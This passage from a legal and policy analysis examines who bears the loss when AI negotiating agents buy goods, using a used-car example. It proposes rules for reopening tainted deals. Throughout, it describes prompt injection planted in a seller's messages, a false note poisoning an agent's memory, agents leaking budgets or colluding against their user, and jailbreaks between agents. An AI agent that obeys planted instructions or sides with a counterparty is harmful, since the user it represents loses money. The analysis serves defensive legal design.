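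Despite its name, an electronic agent is only a tool under the 1999 act. The drafters' commentary treats an order sent by a person's computer the same as one the person types. The drafters also anticipated programs that learn from experience and write their own new instructions, and left courts to adapt the definition to them.

English law reaches a similar result without a special statute. In a 2007 High Court case about insurance software, the judge held that insurers had to honour policies the program issued for them, even when they did not know about the sale.

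The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2025), takes the same approach in its Model Law on Automated Contracting. Under article 5, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed it. The model law expressly covers systems that may respond differently to the same input, as language models do. It has no force until a country enacts it, so for now it mainly shows what legislators may be willing to accept.

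These rules remove only the objection that no human took part. Ordinary contract law still decides whether the agents' messages amount to an offer and an acceptance. If the buyer's agent writes "9,600 is fine, subject to my user's approval", there is probably no contract yet. If it writes "9,600 is agreed", there may well be one, even if the user expected to give final approval. A deployer that wants the user to have final approval should make the agent say so in every offer.

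Section 10 of the US act, which covers errors, is unlikely to help this user. It protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another person's program, for example by ordering ten cars from a dealer's website when she wanted one. If the program gave her no chance to correct the error, she can escape the contract by promptly notifying the seller and returning what she received, provided she hasn't benefited from it. But the rule doesn't cover errors by her own software, which fall under the general law of mistake. It could even work against her, because a private seller who types 960 instead of 9,600 while chatting with her agent might be able to cancel, unless the agent asked him to confirm the price.

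### Whether the agent had authority

When a person hires a human agent, English and American law give the other side three ways to hold her to a deal the agent made. She is bound if the agent had actual authority, meaning that she told the agent to make this kind of deal or the agent could reasonably think she had. She is also bound if the agent had apparent authority, meaning that she led the other side to believe the agent could make the deal, whatever she told the agent in private. Finally, she is bound if she ratified the deal by approving it afterwards.

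Software isn't an agent in the legal sense. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, says that only a person can be an agent and treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even when it malfunctions unexpectedly. UNCITRAL likewise describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality. A program can't owe anyone a duty or pay damages, so the rules on an agent's authority apply to it by analogy at most.

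The company that runs the program (the deployer) is a legal person, however, so the purchase can be described in two ways. Either the user bought the car herself with a tool she rents, or the deployer bought it for her, as her agent, with its own tool. On the second description, agency law applies directly to the deployer.

UNCITRAL's model law doesn't settle which description is right. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, article 7 attributes an action to the person who uses the system to perform it. The accompanying guide suggests looking at factors such as who deploys the system, who controls how it operates and who benefits. In the car example, the user gives the instructions and gets the car, but the deployer controls the model and may earn a commission. The guide adds that someone may be using a system on another person's behalf, and that agency law still applies. A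 deployer may deny in its terms of service that it is anyone's agent, but a court could also consider what the company does and how it advertises.

The two descriptions usually lead to the same answer while the agent stays within its limits. Suppose it agrees to pay 10,500 when the user's limit was 10,000. If a human agent had done this, the user might still be bound, because the dealer didn't know about her limit. In Towers World Airways v PHH Aviation Systems (1991), a company let a pilot use its fuel card for certain flights only, and he charged about $89,000 of fuel for other flights. A US federal appeals court held that the company had to pay because the fuel sellers had reason to think he could use the card. If the software is only a tool, the user normally bears the risk too, because she chose to use it.

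Much therefore depends on what the dealer knew. A dealer who has seen a signed mandate with a limit of 10,000 can't plausibly claim he thought the agent was allowed to go higher. But under the AP2 payment protocol, only the payment companies normally see that limit. If the agent agrees to 10,500, the payment should fail, but the dealer might still argue that the user has promised to buy the car.

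The user can also lose a good objection by waiting. If she learns that the agent exceeded its limit and drives the car for three months before complaining, a court in England or the US could decide that she ratified the purchase. She can't approve the car and reject the price. But ratification generally requires her to know the important facts, so her approval may not count if the deployer misreported the dealer's offer or hid a commission. The safest course is to object in writing as soon as she finds out.

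### When a mistake undoes the deal

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is a leading decision on mistakes in contracts between programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. The trading firm B2C2 sold on it using software designed mostly by one of the firm's directors, Maxime Boonen. When the exchange had too few offers for the software to calculate a price, the software used one Boonen had entered in advance, 10 bitcoin for one unit of ether, another cryptocurrency. The market rate in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin.

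On 13 April, Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update its own pricing program, which could then no longer get prices from other exchanges. Offers on Quoine's exchange dwindled. On 19 April, its system closed the positions of two customers who had borrowed ether, and bought ether for them at the best price on the exchange, which was B2C2's. The customers paid about 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades for ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

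Four of the five judges held that Quoine had breached its contract with B2C2, since Quoine's terms described completed orders as irreversible. They also rejected Quoine's argument that a mistake made the trades invalid.

In Singapore, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knows it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. The majority found no mistake about a term. The price was 10 bitcoin, and both programs had run as programmed. The customers had mistakenly assumed that the exchange wouldn't malfunction.

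The majority also considered whose knowledge would have mattered. Nobody at either firm knew about the trades as they happened, so the judges looked at what Boonen knew from when he wrote the program until the trades. They found that he neither knew nor should have known that only someone making a mistake would accept his price, and that he did not mean to exploit such a mistake. He had chosen the figure mainly to keep the software running and to protect his firm in unusual conditions.

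The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, wrote that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew what was going on would have thought. Boonen himself had emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" when he saw the trades the next morning. Mance thought B2C2 should have had to give up the windfall.

The majority's approach will be hard to apply to a language model because it assumes deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input. Nobody sets in advance the price at which a negotiating agent will settle. The trial judge had also expected the law to develop for programs that could be said to have minds of their own. But part of the majority's approach still applies easily. If a dealer reads the log, sees that the buyer's agent has misunderstood something fundamental, and lets his own agent close the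 deal to profit from it, he has the knowledge the approach requires. A dealer who never reads the log may be better off, so the law could, oddly, encourage dealers not to read their logs.

UNCITRAL's model law has an optional rule that comes closer to Mance's view. Under article 8, a party can't rely on an automated action if the person behind it couldn't reasonably have expected it and the party knew, or should have known, that she didn't. The rule covers programming errors, interference by outsiders, and systems that work as designed but produce a surprise. If an agent offers 96,000 for a car advertised at 9,600, the dealer should realise that something is wrong. If it offers 10,500, he may think that the buyer is keen, and the rule may not help her because both conditions have to hold.

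None of this helps a user whose agent overpaid because it misjudged the market. The Singapore judges cited an English ruling that a contract remains binding when one side was mistaken about a fact that isn't a term of the contract, even if the other side knew of the mistake. The user and the dealer agreed on a price of 9,600, and the 9,000 that similar cars sell for isn't a term of their deal.

### Lies, planted instructions and secret payments

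The user is in a stronger position if the dealer lied. In England and the US, a buyer can generally undo a contract if the other side's false statement of fact led her to make it. A lie about a rival offer can qualify. In Kabatchnick v Hanover-Elm Building Corp. (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a claim by a tenant whose landlord had falsely told him that someone else had offered a higher rent. A dealer who invents a rival offer of 9,500 takes a similar risk, while saying "I can't go any lower" is closer to ordinary haggling.

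The lie may have been read only by software. In English criminal law, the Fraud Act 2006 covers false representations made to a machine. In contract law, a court that treats the agent as the user's tool should probably treat the agent's reliance on the lie as the user's own. Otherwise a dealer could lie freely to any customer who used an agent.

An instruction planted in a message is a lie of this kind if it includes, for example, a false claim that the user has already approved 9,600. A dealer who planted it can't plausibly claim that he believed it. The case is harder if a stranger planted it and the dealer sold honestly, without knowing about it. Under UNCITRAL's optional rule, he could still rely on the deal unless the circumstances should have made him suspicious.

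English law has a particularly strong remedy for bribery. If the other side secretly pays someone's agent, the principal can rescind the contract, and each side gives back what it received. In an 1875 case, a telegraph company employed an engineer to approve work on a cable, and the contractor secretly gave him a share of the job, which is almost the same arrangement that Tirole analysed a century later. The court let the company rescind.

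If a dealer secretly paid the deployer 300, this rule could let the user return the car and recover her 9,600. She wouldn't have to show that the payment changed the price, because English law presumes that a bribe influenced the agent. She could instead keep the car and claim the 300. If an audit showed that an identical car was available for 9,000, returning hers and buying that one would gain her 600 rather than 300, before any deduction for her use of the first car.

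The claim fails if the payment was clearly disclosed beforehand, or if the person who received it owed the principal no duty of loyalty. In August 2025, the UK Supreme Court held that car dealers who arranged loans for their customers and took commissions from the lenders owed no such duty, because they were pursuing their own interests in the sale. A deployer that advertises an agent to bargain for the buyer looks more like a loyal representative than those dealers did, but no English court appears to have decided whether such a deployer owes this duty.

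The rule also fits some kinds of collusion badly. If the dealer's agent persuades the buyer's agent to settle at 9,600 by offering a quicker deal, nobody has received a payment, and the software can't be a bribed agent because it isn't a legal agent. The user would have to argue that the dealer knew her agent was acting against her interests and so couldn't rely on the agent's authority. This argument is established in English law for human agents, but it would apply here only by analogy unless the deployer counts as her agent.

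### Returning the car or disputing the payment

Under Britain's Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013 and the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, a consumer who buys goods from a business entirely at a distance can usually cancel within 14 days of delivery for any reason, without proving that anyone did anything wrong. This is the best remedy when the user's agent bargained badly, which hardly any other rule covers. A car dealer, for example, can deduct money from the refund if the buyer drove the car more than she needed to in order to check it.

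The right doesn't apply if the user buys from a private seller or as a business. It also doesn't normally apply if she signs at the dealership, as CarEdge's American customers do at the end of a negotiation. She is more likely to be able to cancel the deal if she leaves more of it to the agent.

US federal law gives buyers no general right to cancel an online purchase or a car purchase, but some states give them more rights. A California law that was due to take effect on 1 October 2026 lets people return most used cars costing up to $50,000 within three days, for a fee.

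The user might instead ask her bank to refund the payment, arguing that she didn't authorise it. The legal definitions of an unauthorised payment make this difficult.

| Payment | Law | When it counts as unauthorised |
|---|---|---|
| US debit card or bank transfer | Regulation E | Another person made it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit. It doesn't count if she gave that person the means to pay, unless she has told the bank to stop accepting payments from them |
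| US credit card | Truth in Lending Act | Another person made it without actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder got no benefit |
| British card or bank transfer | Payment Services Regulations 2017 | The payer didn't consent to it in the way she had agreed with her bank |

A payment of 9,600 by an agent with a limit of 10,000 is authorised under all three, so a complaint that the user overpaid is about the deal, not the payment. She gave the agent permission to pay, and in the US the car also counts as a benefit to her.

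Liability for a payment of 10,500 is less clear. Under Regulation E, a consumer who gives someone her card and PIN is liable even if that person spends more than she allowed, until she notifies the bank. If a court applied this rule to a deployer, her first step after any unexpected transaction should be to revoke the agent's access with the bank as well as in the app.

The hardest case is a hijacked agent that sends money to a stranger. The user has received nothing, so the benefit test doesn't prevent a refund in the US. But her bank could argue that she made the payment herself, using the agent as her tool, or that she had given the deployer access. In Britain it could argue that the agent followed the agreed procedure. She would have a better case if the attacker had stolen her card details and made the payment himself. It seems arbitrary that her refund should depend on which method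 he used. These laws predate shopping agents, and how they apply to a hijacked one is unsettled.

If she paid by credit card in Britain, she may also have a claim against the card company. Under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, the company shares the dealer's liability for false statements and breaches of contract when the item costs more than £100 and no more than £30,000. This helps her if the dealer lied about the car, but not if he only got a good price for it.

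### Who answers for the loss

If the sale stands, the user may still be able to recover her loss. A merchant is responsible for what its software says. In Moffatt v Air Canada (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after buying his ticket, but another page on the site contradicted this. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's statements. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body, held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and awarded the customer C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

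The decision doesn't bind other courts, but the same reasoning would apply to a dealer whose agent says a car has had one owner when it has had four. The decision doesn't address mistakes by the customer's own agent.

British regulators take a similar position. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) notes that the CMA can use its direct enforcement powers against conduct by AI agents as well as by people. The guidance isn't legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* points out, but the consumer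 law behind it is.

The guidance mostly concerns merchants' agents, but one example is a service whose agent finds and recommends the cheapest deals for its customers. That service should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks results and any links to suppliers. A car-buying service that hid a commission would therefore risk action by the CMA, whether or not the commission entitled its user to undo the sale.

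If an agent simply performs badly, the deployer is also the obvious party for the user to claim against, because she has a contract with it. In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires a business to provide services with reasonable care and skill. A poor result doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful negotiator sometimes gets a poor price. Evidence that the deployer knew from its tests that the agent leaked budgets would be much stronger. The deployer can't exclude this duty in its terms. It may try to cap the compensation it pays, but the cap has to be fair and can't be lower than what she paid for the service.

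It is harder for the user to recover a loss from the model's developer, unless the developer is also the deployer. The user usually has no contract with the developer, and courts in England and the US are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses outside a contract. The EU's Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses such as overpaying for a car. The deployer may be able to recover some of its own loss from the developer, depending on their contract.

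In 2025, the European Law Institute, an independent body that proposes legal reforms, published model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts. The rules are proposals and aren't legally binding. They broadly treat the assistant's actions as the consumer's own, so she can't disown a purchase merely because software made it. They also require the company that supplies the assistant to let her control it and to disclose conflicts of interest. This division of responsibility is sensible because the supplier can see how the assistant works and the seller can't.

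*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of terms that firms could adopt for deals with each other. The European Law Institute hasn't yet approved it. Firms that trade repeatedly have good reason to agree on such terms, because UNCITRAL's model law lets the parties choose their own rules on attribution and unexpected actions.

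### The car bought at 9,600

Suppose the user is a consumer in England. Her agent emails a dealer to accept an offer of a car for 9,600, which is within her limit of 10,000. The agent pays, and the dealer delivers the car. She almost certainly has a contract, because the two sides agreed on a car and a price and the agent stayed within its authority. She can't object that only software read the emails, and she can't plead mistake, because nobody was wrong about the terms.

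She can cancel within 14 days of delivery. After that, her position depends on why she paid so much.

| Why she paid 9,600 | Whether she can undo the sale in England | Whom she might claim against |
|---|---|---|
| The agent bargained badly | No | The deployer, if it failed to use reasonable care and skill |
| The dealer planted an instruction | Probably, for misrepresentation | The dealer, and perhaps the deployer for poor security |
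| The dealers fixed their prices | Probably not for that reason alone | The dealers, under competition law |
| Her agent sided with the dealer's agent, and nobody was paid | Perhaps, if the dealer knew it was acting against her | The deployer |
| The dealer secretly paid the deployer 300 | Yes, if the deployer owed her a duty of loyalty | The deployer for the 300, or the deployer or dealer for her loss |

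In Massachusetts, the contract would be at least as secure, because section 14 explicitly allows a contract to form without anyone reviewing its terms. She would have no 14-day right to cancel, so she would need to prove fraud or some other wrong to return the car. Her bank probably would not treat the payment as unauthorised.

The English buyer may not suspect anything for weeks, and an auditor who has to replay the deal and examine the deployer's commissions is unlikely to finish within the 14 days she has to cancel. If a quick look at other dealers' prices suggests that 9,600 was too much, she should cancel the deal before investigating it.

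## Choosing which deals are final and which can be reopened

The English buyer could return her car within 14 days without giving a reason. After that, she had only the remedies the law provides. A deployer, marketplace or legislature may want to add its own rule. Under a finality rule, a completed deal stands. Merits review lets someone reopen a deal because its terms were poor. Integrity review lets someone reopen it only because of how the agents reached it: through fraud, hijacking, collusion, a hidden conflict of interest, or an agent exceeding its authority.

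Few existing agents could undo a deal by themselves. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that remember things between tasks, found some way of reversing an agent's actions in only 27 of 435 works. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found that technical designs often retry failed tasks, but only two of the designs it reviewed clearly included recovery. Retrying doesn't reverse a payment that has gone out, and may send a second one. For now, any rule for reopening deals has to work mainly through people, contracts and refunds.

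### The case for finality

Dealers plan around the deals they make. After selling the car for 9,600, a dealer might turn away another buyer and spend 8,500 on a replacement. If the sale is reversed three weeks later, he has two cars to sell and less cash than he expected. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which proposes tools for undoing agents' actions, adds that online merchants may struggle to predict demand if the rate of cancelled orders varies a lot.

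These costs are real, but only an honest dealer can fairly complain about them, because one who planted an instruction in his message knew that the sale was unsound. The costs also grow with time, and a dealer probably won't have replaced the car by the next morning. His reliance on the deal is a good reason to set a short deadline for review, but it doesn't justify refusing all review.

A second worry is that users would escape deals they merely regret. Suppose a user buys a car for 9,000 and sees a similar one for 8,700 a week later. If she can reopen any deal with poor terms, the sale binds the dealer but leaves her free to keep shopping. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* also warns of moral hazard, where people take less care because someone else bears the loss from their mistakes. If deals were easy to undo, developers would have less reason to build good safeguards, and users less reason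 to monitor their agents.

This argument is strong against merits review but weaker against integrity review, because regret isn't a ground for integrity review. Some users will allege hijacking when their real complaint is the price, but a reviewer can discourage this by charging a fee and refunding it to users who win.

Review can also cost more than a deal is worth. It isn't worth spending 60 to investigate the purchase of a single phone case for 20. But if one fault added 4 to the price of each of 5,000 phone cases, users lost 20,000 in total, and a single investigation could be well worth paying for.

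### The case for review

When an agent haggles for a user, her absence is a good reason to let her see the log, but reopening the deal is justified only if something in the log is wrong. It seems fair to hold people who haggle for themselves to the result, because they hear every offer and can walk away. A user whose agent haggled heard none of the offers, but she may have approved the final price. People have also long let brokers bargain out of their hearing, and they still have to honour those deals.

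The harm is also hard to notice. The participants in Anthropic's office market couldn't tell when a weaker agent had served them worse, and a buyer who pays 9,600 after a first quote of 10,400 may feel pleased. This is a reason to allow some form of review, but a system that waits for complaints will miss most of the harm, so auditors need to be able to start a review too. If the deadline for review always ran from the date of sale, it would expire before many users suspected anything.

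The best argument for review is that copies of an agent share their weaknesses, so one flaw can affect thousands of deals. If all those deals are final, an attacker who exploits the flaw keeps everything he gained before the deployer fixed it.

The deployer can repair that damage only if it knows which deals the fault affected. Suppose someone gets a false note into the agent's memory in March ("this dealer's prices already include the discount") and the deployer finds it in June. According to *Always-On Agents*, the vast majority of the systems it surveyed offer no way to identify the decisions that relied on such a note. A deployer should therefore log which stored notes its agent used in each negotiation.

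Finally, the possibility of review may deter cheating. How well this works depends on how often reviewers catch cheating and how large the penalty is.

### What arbitration leaves open to challenge

An arbitrator is a private judge whose decision, called an award, the two sides agree in advance to accept. American courts enforce awards without hearing the case again. The Federal Arbitration Act, in the U.S. Code's *9 U.S.C. § 10* (2024), gives four grounds for setting one aside:

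- someone obtained the award by corruption, fraud or undue means;
- an arbitrator was corrupt or evidently partial;
- the arbitrators' misconduct, such as refusing to hear important evidence, harmed a party's rights;
- the arbitrators exceeded their powers, or used them so badly that they made no definite award.

An ordinary mistake about the facts or the law isn't on the list.

In Hall Street Associates v. Mattel (2008), the Supreme Court considered whether the two sides could add to this list. A landlord wanted the toy company Mattel to pay for cleaning up polluted well water at a former factory. Both sides had agreed that a court should overturn the arbitrator's decision if he got the law wrong. The arbitrator ruled for Mattel, but a judge found a legal error and sent the case back. The arbitrator then ruled for the landlord, and an appeals court objected to the judge's intervention.

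The Supreme Court held that parties using the act's fast-track procedure can't add legal error to the grounds for review. Justice David Souter wrote that the act allows "just the limited review" arbitration needs to settle disputes quickly, and that wider review would turn arbitration into the first stage of a lawsuit. Justice John Paul Stevens objected in dissent that the court was refusing to enforce a perfectly reasonable and fairly negotiated agreement.

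Most of the grounds for overturning an arbitrator's award apply easily to agents. A dealer's secret payment to the company that runs the agent resembles corruption, a planted instruction resembles fraud, and an agent that spends 10,500 against a limit of 10,000 has exceeded its powers. Partiality needs adjusting because a buyer's agent, unlike an arbitrator, should favour one side. It is a problem when the agent favours the dealer or the company that runs the agent over the buyer.

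Arbitration also normally lets each side present its case before the arbitrator decides, whereas a user may learn about her agent's deal only after it is done. The case for making the deal final is therefore weaker than it is for an arbitration award. There is also no good reason to copy arbitration's ban on wider review, which rests on the wording of one statute. A dealer who wants to attract customers by accepting returns for any reason should be free to do so.

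Even a short list of grounds can leave room for argument. Before Hall Street, courts could also refuse to enforce an award that showed "manifest disregard" of the law. *The Mess of Manifest Disregard* (2009) reports that, 18 months after the decision, three federal appeals courts disagreed about whether this ground had survived. A rule for agent deals should exclude a poor price as a ground, or users will try to fit it under one of the listed grounds.

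### How stock markets cancel trades

Stock markets take nearly the opposite approach and cancel some trades because of their price, regardless of who was at fault. The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, strongly influenced today's rules. Mary Schapiro then headed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock market. Her *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (Schapiro, 2010) described a stock that opened above $40, traded at a penny and closed above $40 again.

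After trading closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 pm at prices at least 60% away from the last price before 2:40. Under this rule, a seller who had let a $40 share go for $15 got it back, but one who had sold at $17 lost $23. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades and let many others at very poor prices stand.

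The uncertainty had already done harm during the crash. A firm that buys shares from one trader and sells them to another can end up with a large unwanted position if an exchange cancels only one of the trades. According to FOW, firms weighed this risk, among other things, when their automated systems paused, and some then stopped bidding. In *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities*, the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee on Emerging Regulatory Issues (2011) concluded that traders were more uncertain because they didn't know at what point exchanges would cancel trades, and it wanted rules written in advance.

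The current rules are much more precise. *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, from the American broker regulator FINRA, covers trades made off the exchanges. An official compares the trade's price with that of the last sale before it. Outside normal hours, the official can cancel the trade if the gap is at least 20% for shares up to $25, 10% for shares up to $50, and 6% for more expensive ones. The official generally has to act within 30 minutes of learning about the trade, and at the latest by the start of trading the next day.

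During normal hours, the markets now rely mainly on price bands, which prevent most trades too far from recent prices. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) sets out Nasdaq's case for letting trades inside the bands stand, with a few exceptions, such as when the reference price was wrong. Nasdaq argued that bands may protect investors better than cancellation because they prevent the bad trade. For a shopping agent, the equivalent is code that blocks any purchase priced far above the other quotes.

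The percentages don't carry over to cars. A price of 9,600 is 6.7% above 9,000, so it would count as clearly erroneous under the 6% limit. But two cars of the same model and age can differ in price by far more than 6% because of their mileage and condition. An official can cancel a share trade on price alone because every share of a company's common stock is the same and the last sale may be seconds old, so everyone can see the right price. Few of the things that agents haggle over have a price that clear.

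### What each rule would cost users

Suppose a service handles 10,000 deals a year, 1% of them are tainted, and each tainted deal costs the user 600. If every deal is final, users lose 60,000 a year on the 100 tainted deals.

Under merits review, many people complain. Suppose 2,000 users challenge their deals, each review costs 40, and the reviews recover 80% of the losses from tainted deals. Under integrity review, there are only 300 challenges. Each costs 60, because the reviewer has to examine logs and perhaps replay the negotiation, and the reviews recover 60% because wrongdoing is harder to prove than a poor price. If users bear the cost of the reviews, directly or through higher fees, the totals are:

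| Rule | Cost of reviews | Losses not recovered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finality | 0 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Merits review | 80,000 | 12,000 | 92,000 |
| Integrity review | 18,000 | 24,000 | 42,000 |

Integrity review saves users 18,000 a year compared with finality. With *t* tainted deals, finality costs users 600*t* and integrity review costs them 18,000 + 240*t*. Both rules cost 30,000 when *t* is 50, a rate of 0.5%. The saving also disappears if the number of challenges doubles to 600, or if the reviews recover only 30% of the losses. A service that doesn't know how many of its deals are tainted therefore can't assume that integrity review will save its users money.

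The table omits a benefit of merits review, which is that some of the 2,000 users would also win money back on deals that were poor but honest. If they recovered 60,000 this way, the net cost to users would drop to 32,000, the lowest of the three. But that money would come from dealers who did nothing wrong. Dealers would need to charge about 6 more per car to make up for it, so users as a group would probably pay much of it back, and the 80,000 cost of the reviews would remain.

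The same reasoning applies to the money that integrity review recovers. When a dealer returns 600 to a user, the user gains only what the dealer loses. Refunds don't make the two groups richer overall, and the reviews cost 18,000. Fairness may justify that cost, since the dealer had no right to the money. The gain to society has to come from deterring cheating and from people trusting agents enough to make worthwhile deals through them.

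A refund by itself doesn't deter much. Suppose a dealer can raise the price from 9,000 to 9,600 by planting an instruction, and has a 60% chance of having to return the extra 600. On average, he still gains 0.4 × 600, or 240, so cheating is profitable unless he also faces a penalty of more than 240 / 0.6, or 400, when caught. As with side deals, the penalty has to be much larger if reviewers catch fewer cheats.

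The trust that reviews create might be worth more than the refunds. In a survey that Lewis Silkin cites, 60% of consumers said they would stop using an AI shopping agent after one mistake. If the possibility of review leads to nine extra sales a year, each with a surplus of 2,000 like the used car, it creates 18,000 in value, enough to cover the cost of the reviews. But if fear of cancellation prevents nine such sales, the total cost to society doubles. Nobody has measured either effect for negotiating agents, so a service should try a narrow rule before adopting a broad one.

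### Writing the rule

A marketplace for used cars could begin with these settings and adjust them as it learns how many challenges succeed.

| Part of the rule | Starting point |
|---|---|
| Grounds | Deception or planted instructions, hijacking, collusion, an undisclosed payment, exceeded authority, or an obvious pricing error |
| Time to undo the sale | 30 days from delivery, or two days for an obvious pricing error |
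| Time to claim money | One year after the user could have discovered the problem, and at most three years after the sale |
| Minimum loss | 300 for one deal, with no minimum when many deals share a fault |
| Burden of proof | The user gives a specific reason; the deployer then produces the records; the reviewer decides what probably happened |
| Remedy | A refund of the overpayment or reversal of the sale, with a penalty for anyone who cheated |

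All but one of the grounds for reopening a deal concern how the agents reached it. The exception is an obvious error, such as a payment of 96,000 for a car advertised at 9,600. The stock market's approach works here because anyone can see the mistake without knowing exactly what the car is worth. To keep this exception narrow, the rule could require a price at least double that of any similar car on sale.

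The deadline for undoing a sale should be shorter than the deadline for claiming money, because undoing a sale disrupts the dealer's business more as time passes, while a claim for money disrupts it much less. The longer deadline for money claims allows for harm that users are slow to notice, and it requires the deployer to keep its logs for at least three years. A marketplace can also hold the buyer's money for a day or two before paying the dealer, which makes mistakes found in that time much easier to reverse.

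*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that contracts for high-value deals name the arbitrators, the standard of evidence and the cancellation period, but notes that this process works only at human speed. If agents sell the same item five times in an hour, four later buyers will be relying on the first sale by the time someone reviews it the next day. Goods that are resold that quickly need stronger checks before they are sold.

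**Minimum loss.** If 60 of the 300 challenges succeed in full, a challenger has a 20% chance of winning. A review that costs 60 is then worthwhile only if the loss exceeds 300 (60 / 0.2). Someone could exploit this minimum by cheating each user out of 299, so it shouldn't apply when many deals share the same fault.

**Burden of proof.** If a user had to prove that her agent was hijacked, most valid claims would fail, because the deployer holds the evidence. But she should have to give a reason, such as a commission she has just learned about, and disliking the price isn't enough. Nasdaq similarly requires anyone who wants a trade cancelled to state the facts behind the request. If the deployer has deleted the log, the reviewer can assume that it would have supported her claim against the deployer. The reviewer shouldn't hold the missing log against the dealer, who had no control over it.

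The dealer needs a fair hearing too. *When Agents Act Unwatched* finds that people who never chose to use an agent, and may have no access to its log, have the fewest ways to challenge its actions. The dealer is one of them. Nasdaq generally tells the other side about a valid request within 30 minutes, and the dealer should likewise see the part of the log that concerns him and be able to respond. The rule should also let him challenge a deal himself, for example if a buyer's agent tricked his software into selling a car for 900.

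Undoing a sale is often more than the problem requires. An older rule, described in FINRA's *Notice to Members 00-10*, let Nasdaq officials change the terms of a trade instead of cancelling it. When a planted message has influenced an agent, a reviewer can estimate the right terms by replaying the negotiation many times without the message. If the user paid 9,600 for a car and the replays average 9,050, the dealer refunds 550 and the user keeps the car. Similarly, under the Federal Arbitration Act, a court that sets aside an award can sometimes send the dispute back for a new hearing.

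Rules for reopening deals don't bind a dealer who never agreed to them. Under Instinet's *Clearly Erroneous Transaction Policy*, clients accept the trading platform's right to cancel or modify their trades simply by using the system. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that two users could agree in advance to reverse a payment if a neutral third party finds that one agent had jailbroken the other (tricked it into ignoring its rules). A marketplace can write such terms into its contracts with dealers. But a service like CarEdge, whose agent emails dealerships that may never have signed anything, can promise its users compensation only from its own money. To undo a sale, it needs the dealer's consent or a court order.

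### Whether a terrible price is proof enough

One objection to integrity review is that it leaves out the most obvious evidence, the price. If an agent paid 13,000 for a car that others sell for 9,000, surely something went wrong, and it seems unfair to make the user find out what it was.

A high price is weaker evidence that a deal is tainted if sound deals often have similar prices. Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 deals are tainted. If 80% of the tainted deals and 20% of the sound ones are at least 6% above the usual price, then 80 tainted deals and 1,980 sound ones are priced that high. A user who paid 9,600 when the usual price was 9,000 would have about a 4% chance of holding a tainted deal.

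Now suppose that 20% of tainted deals but only 0.2% of sound ones are at least 40% above the usual price. About 40 deals would be priced that high, and half of them would be tainted. These percentages are invented, but they show that an extreme price is much stronger evidence of a tainted deal than a mildly bad one, even though half the deals with extreme prices may be sound. In those, the user may have wanted a rare colour, or the agent may have misread the mileage.

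An extreme price alone should therefore be enough to start a review. The deployer, which has the log, would then have to explain how its agent arrived at the price, and compensate the user if it couldn't. Reviewing all 40 deals would cost only 2,400. The dealer should keep his sale unless the review turns up evidence against him, because a high price doesn't show which side was at fault.

A cheat who knows the exact threshold for starting a review will stay just below it, so a service can keep that threshold secret as long as it publishes the grounds for undoing a sale. Dealers need those grounds to judge whether a sale is safe, but they can do so without knowing which sales an auditor will look at.

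### Which deals the rule would reopen

A user whose agent ran on a weaker model and paid 9,600 has no claim against the dealer, who bargained honestly with her agent. Reopening the sale would make every dealer responsible for the quality of his customers' software, which he can neither inspect nor improve. The user can pursue the deployer if it advertised a much better agent than it supplied.

The result is less comfortable when the dealer asks for the user's limit and the agent reveals it. The sale stands even if he then charges her 9,950, because he simply asked, as car dealers do. If the deployer had promised to keep the limit secret, it owes her compensation, and a reviewer can work out the amount by replaying the negotiation with the limit withheld. The user could undo the sale or recover the difference if the dealer had deceived her agent by promising that he wouldn't see the answer,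 as the agent Inject+Voss did in the MIT competition.

If the dealer hijacked the agent with a planted instruction, the user should be able to return the car or keep it at the price estimated from the replays. Either way, the dealer should pay the penalty, since otherwise he risks little by trying.

Collusion between the two agents is harder to judge, because the dealer may not have known about it. Suppose his agent offered the buyer's agent a quick settlement at 9,600 in return for favourable treatment on later deals. He should refund the overpayment even if he never read the messages, because he chose the software and gained from what it did. The penalty should apply only if he knew about the collusion or ignored a warning.

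When competing dealers have fixed their prices, undoing every sale would mean that hundreds of buyers return cars they are happy with. It is simpler for the dealers to refund the overcharge, which a reviewer can calculate for all the buyers together. Under this rule, a dealer outside the group owes nothing, even if they also charged 9,600 because that had become the going rate.

### When the dealer did nothing wrong

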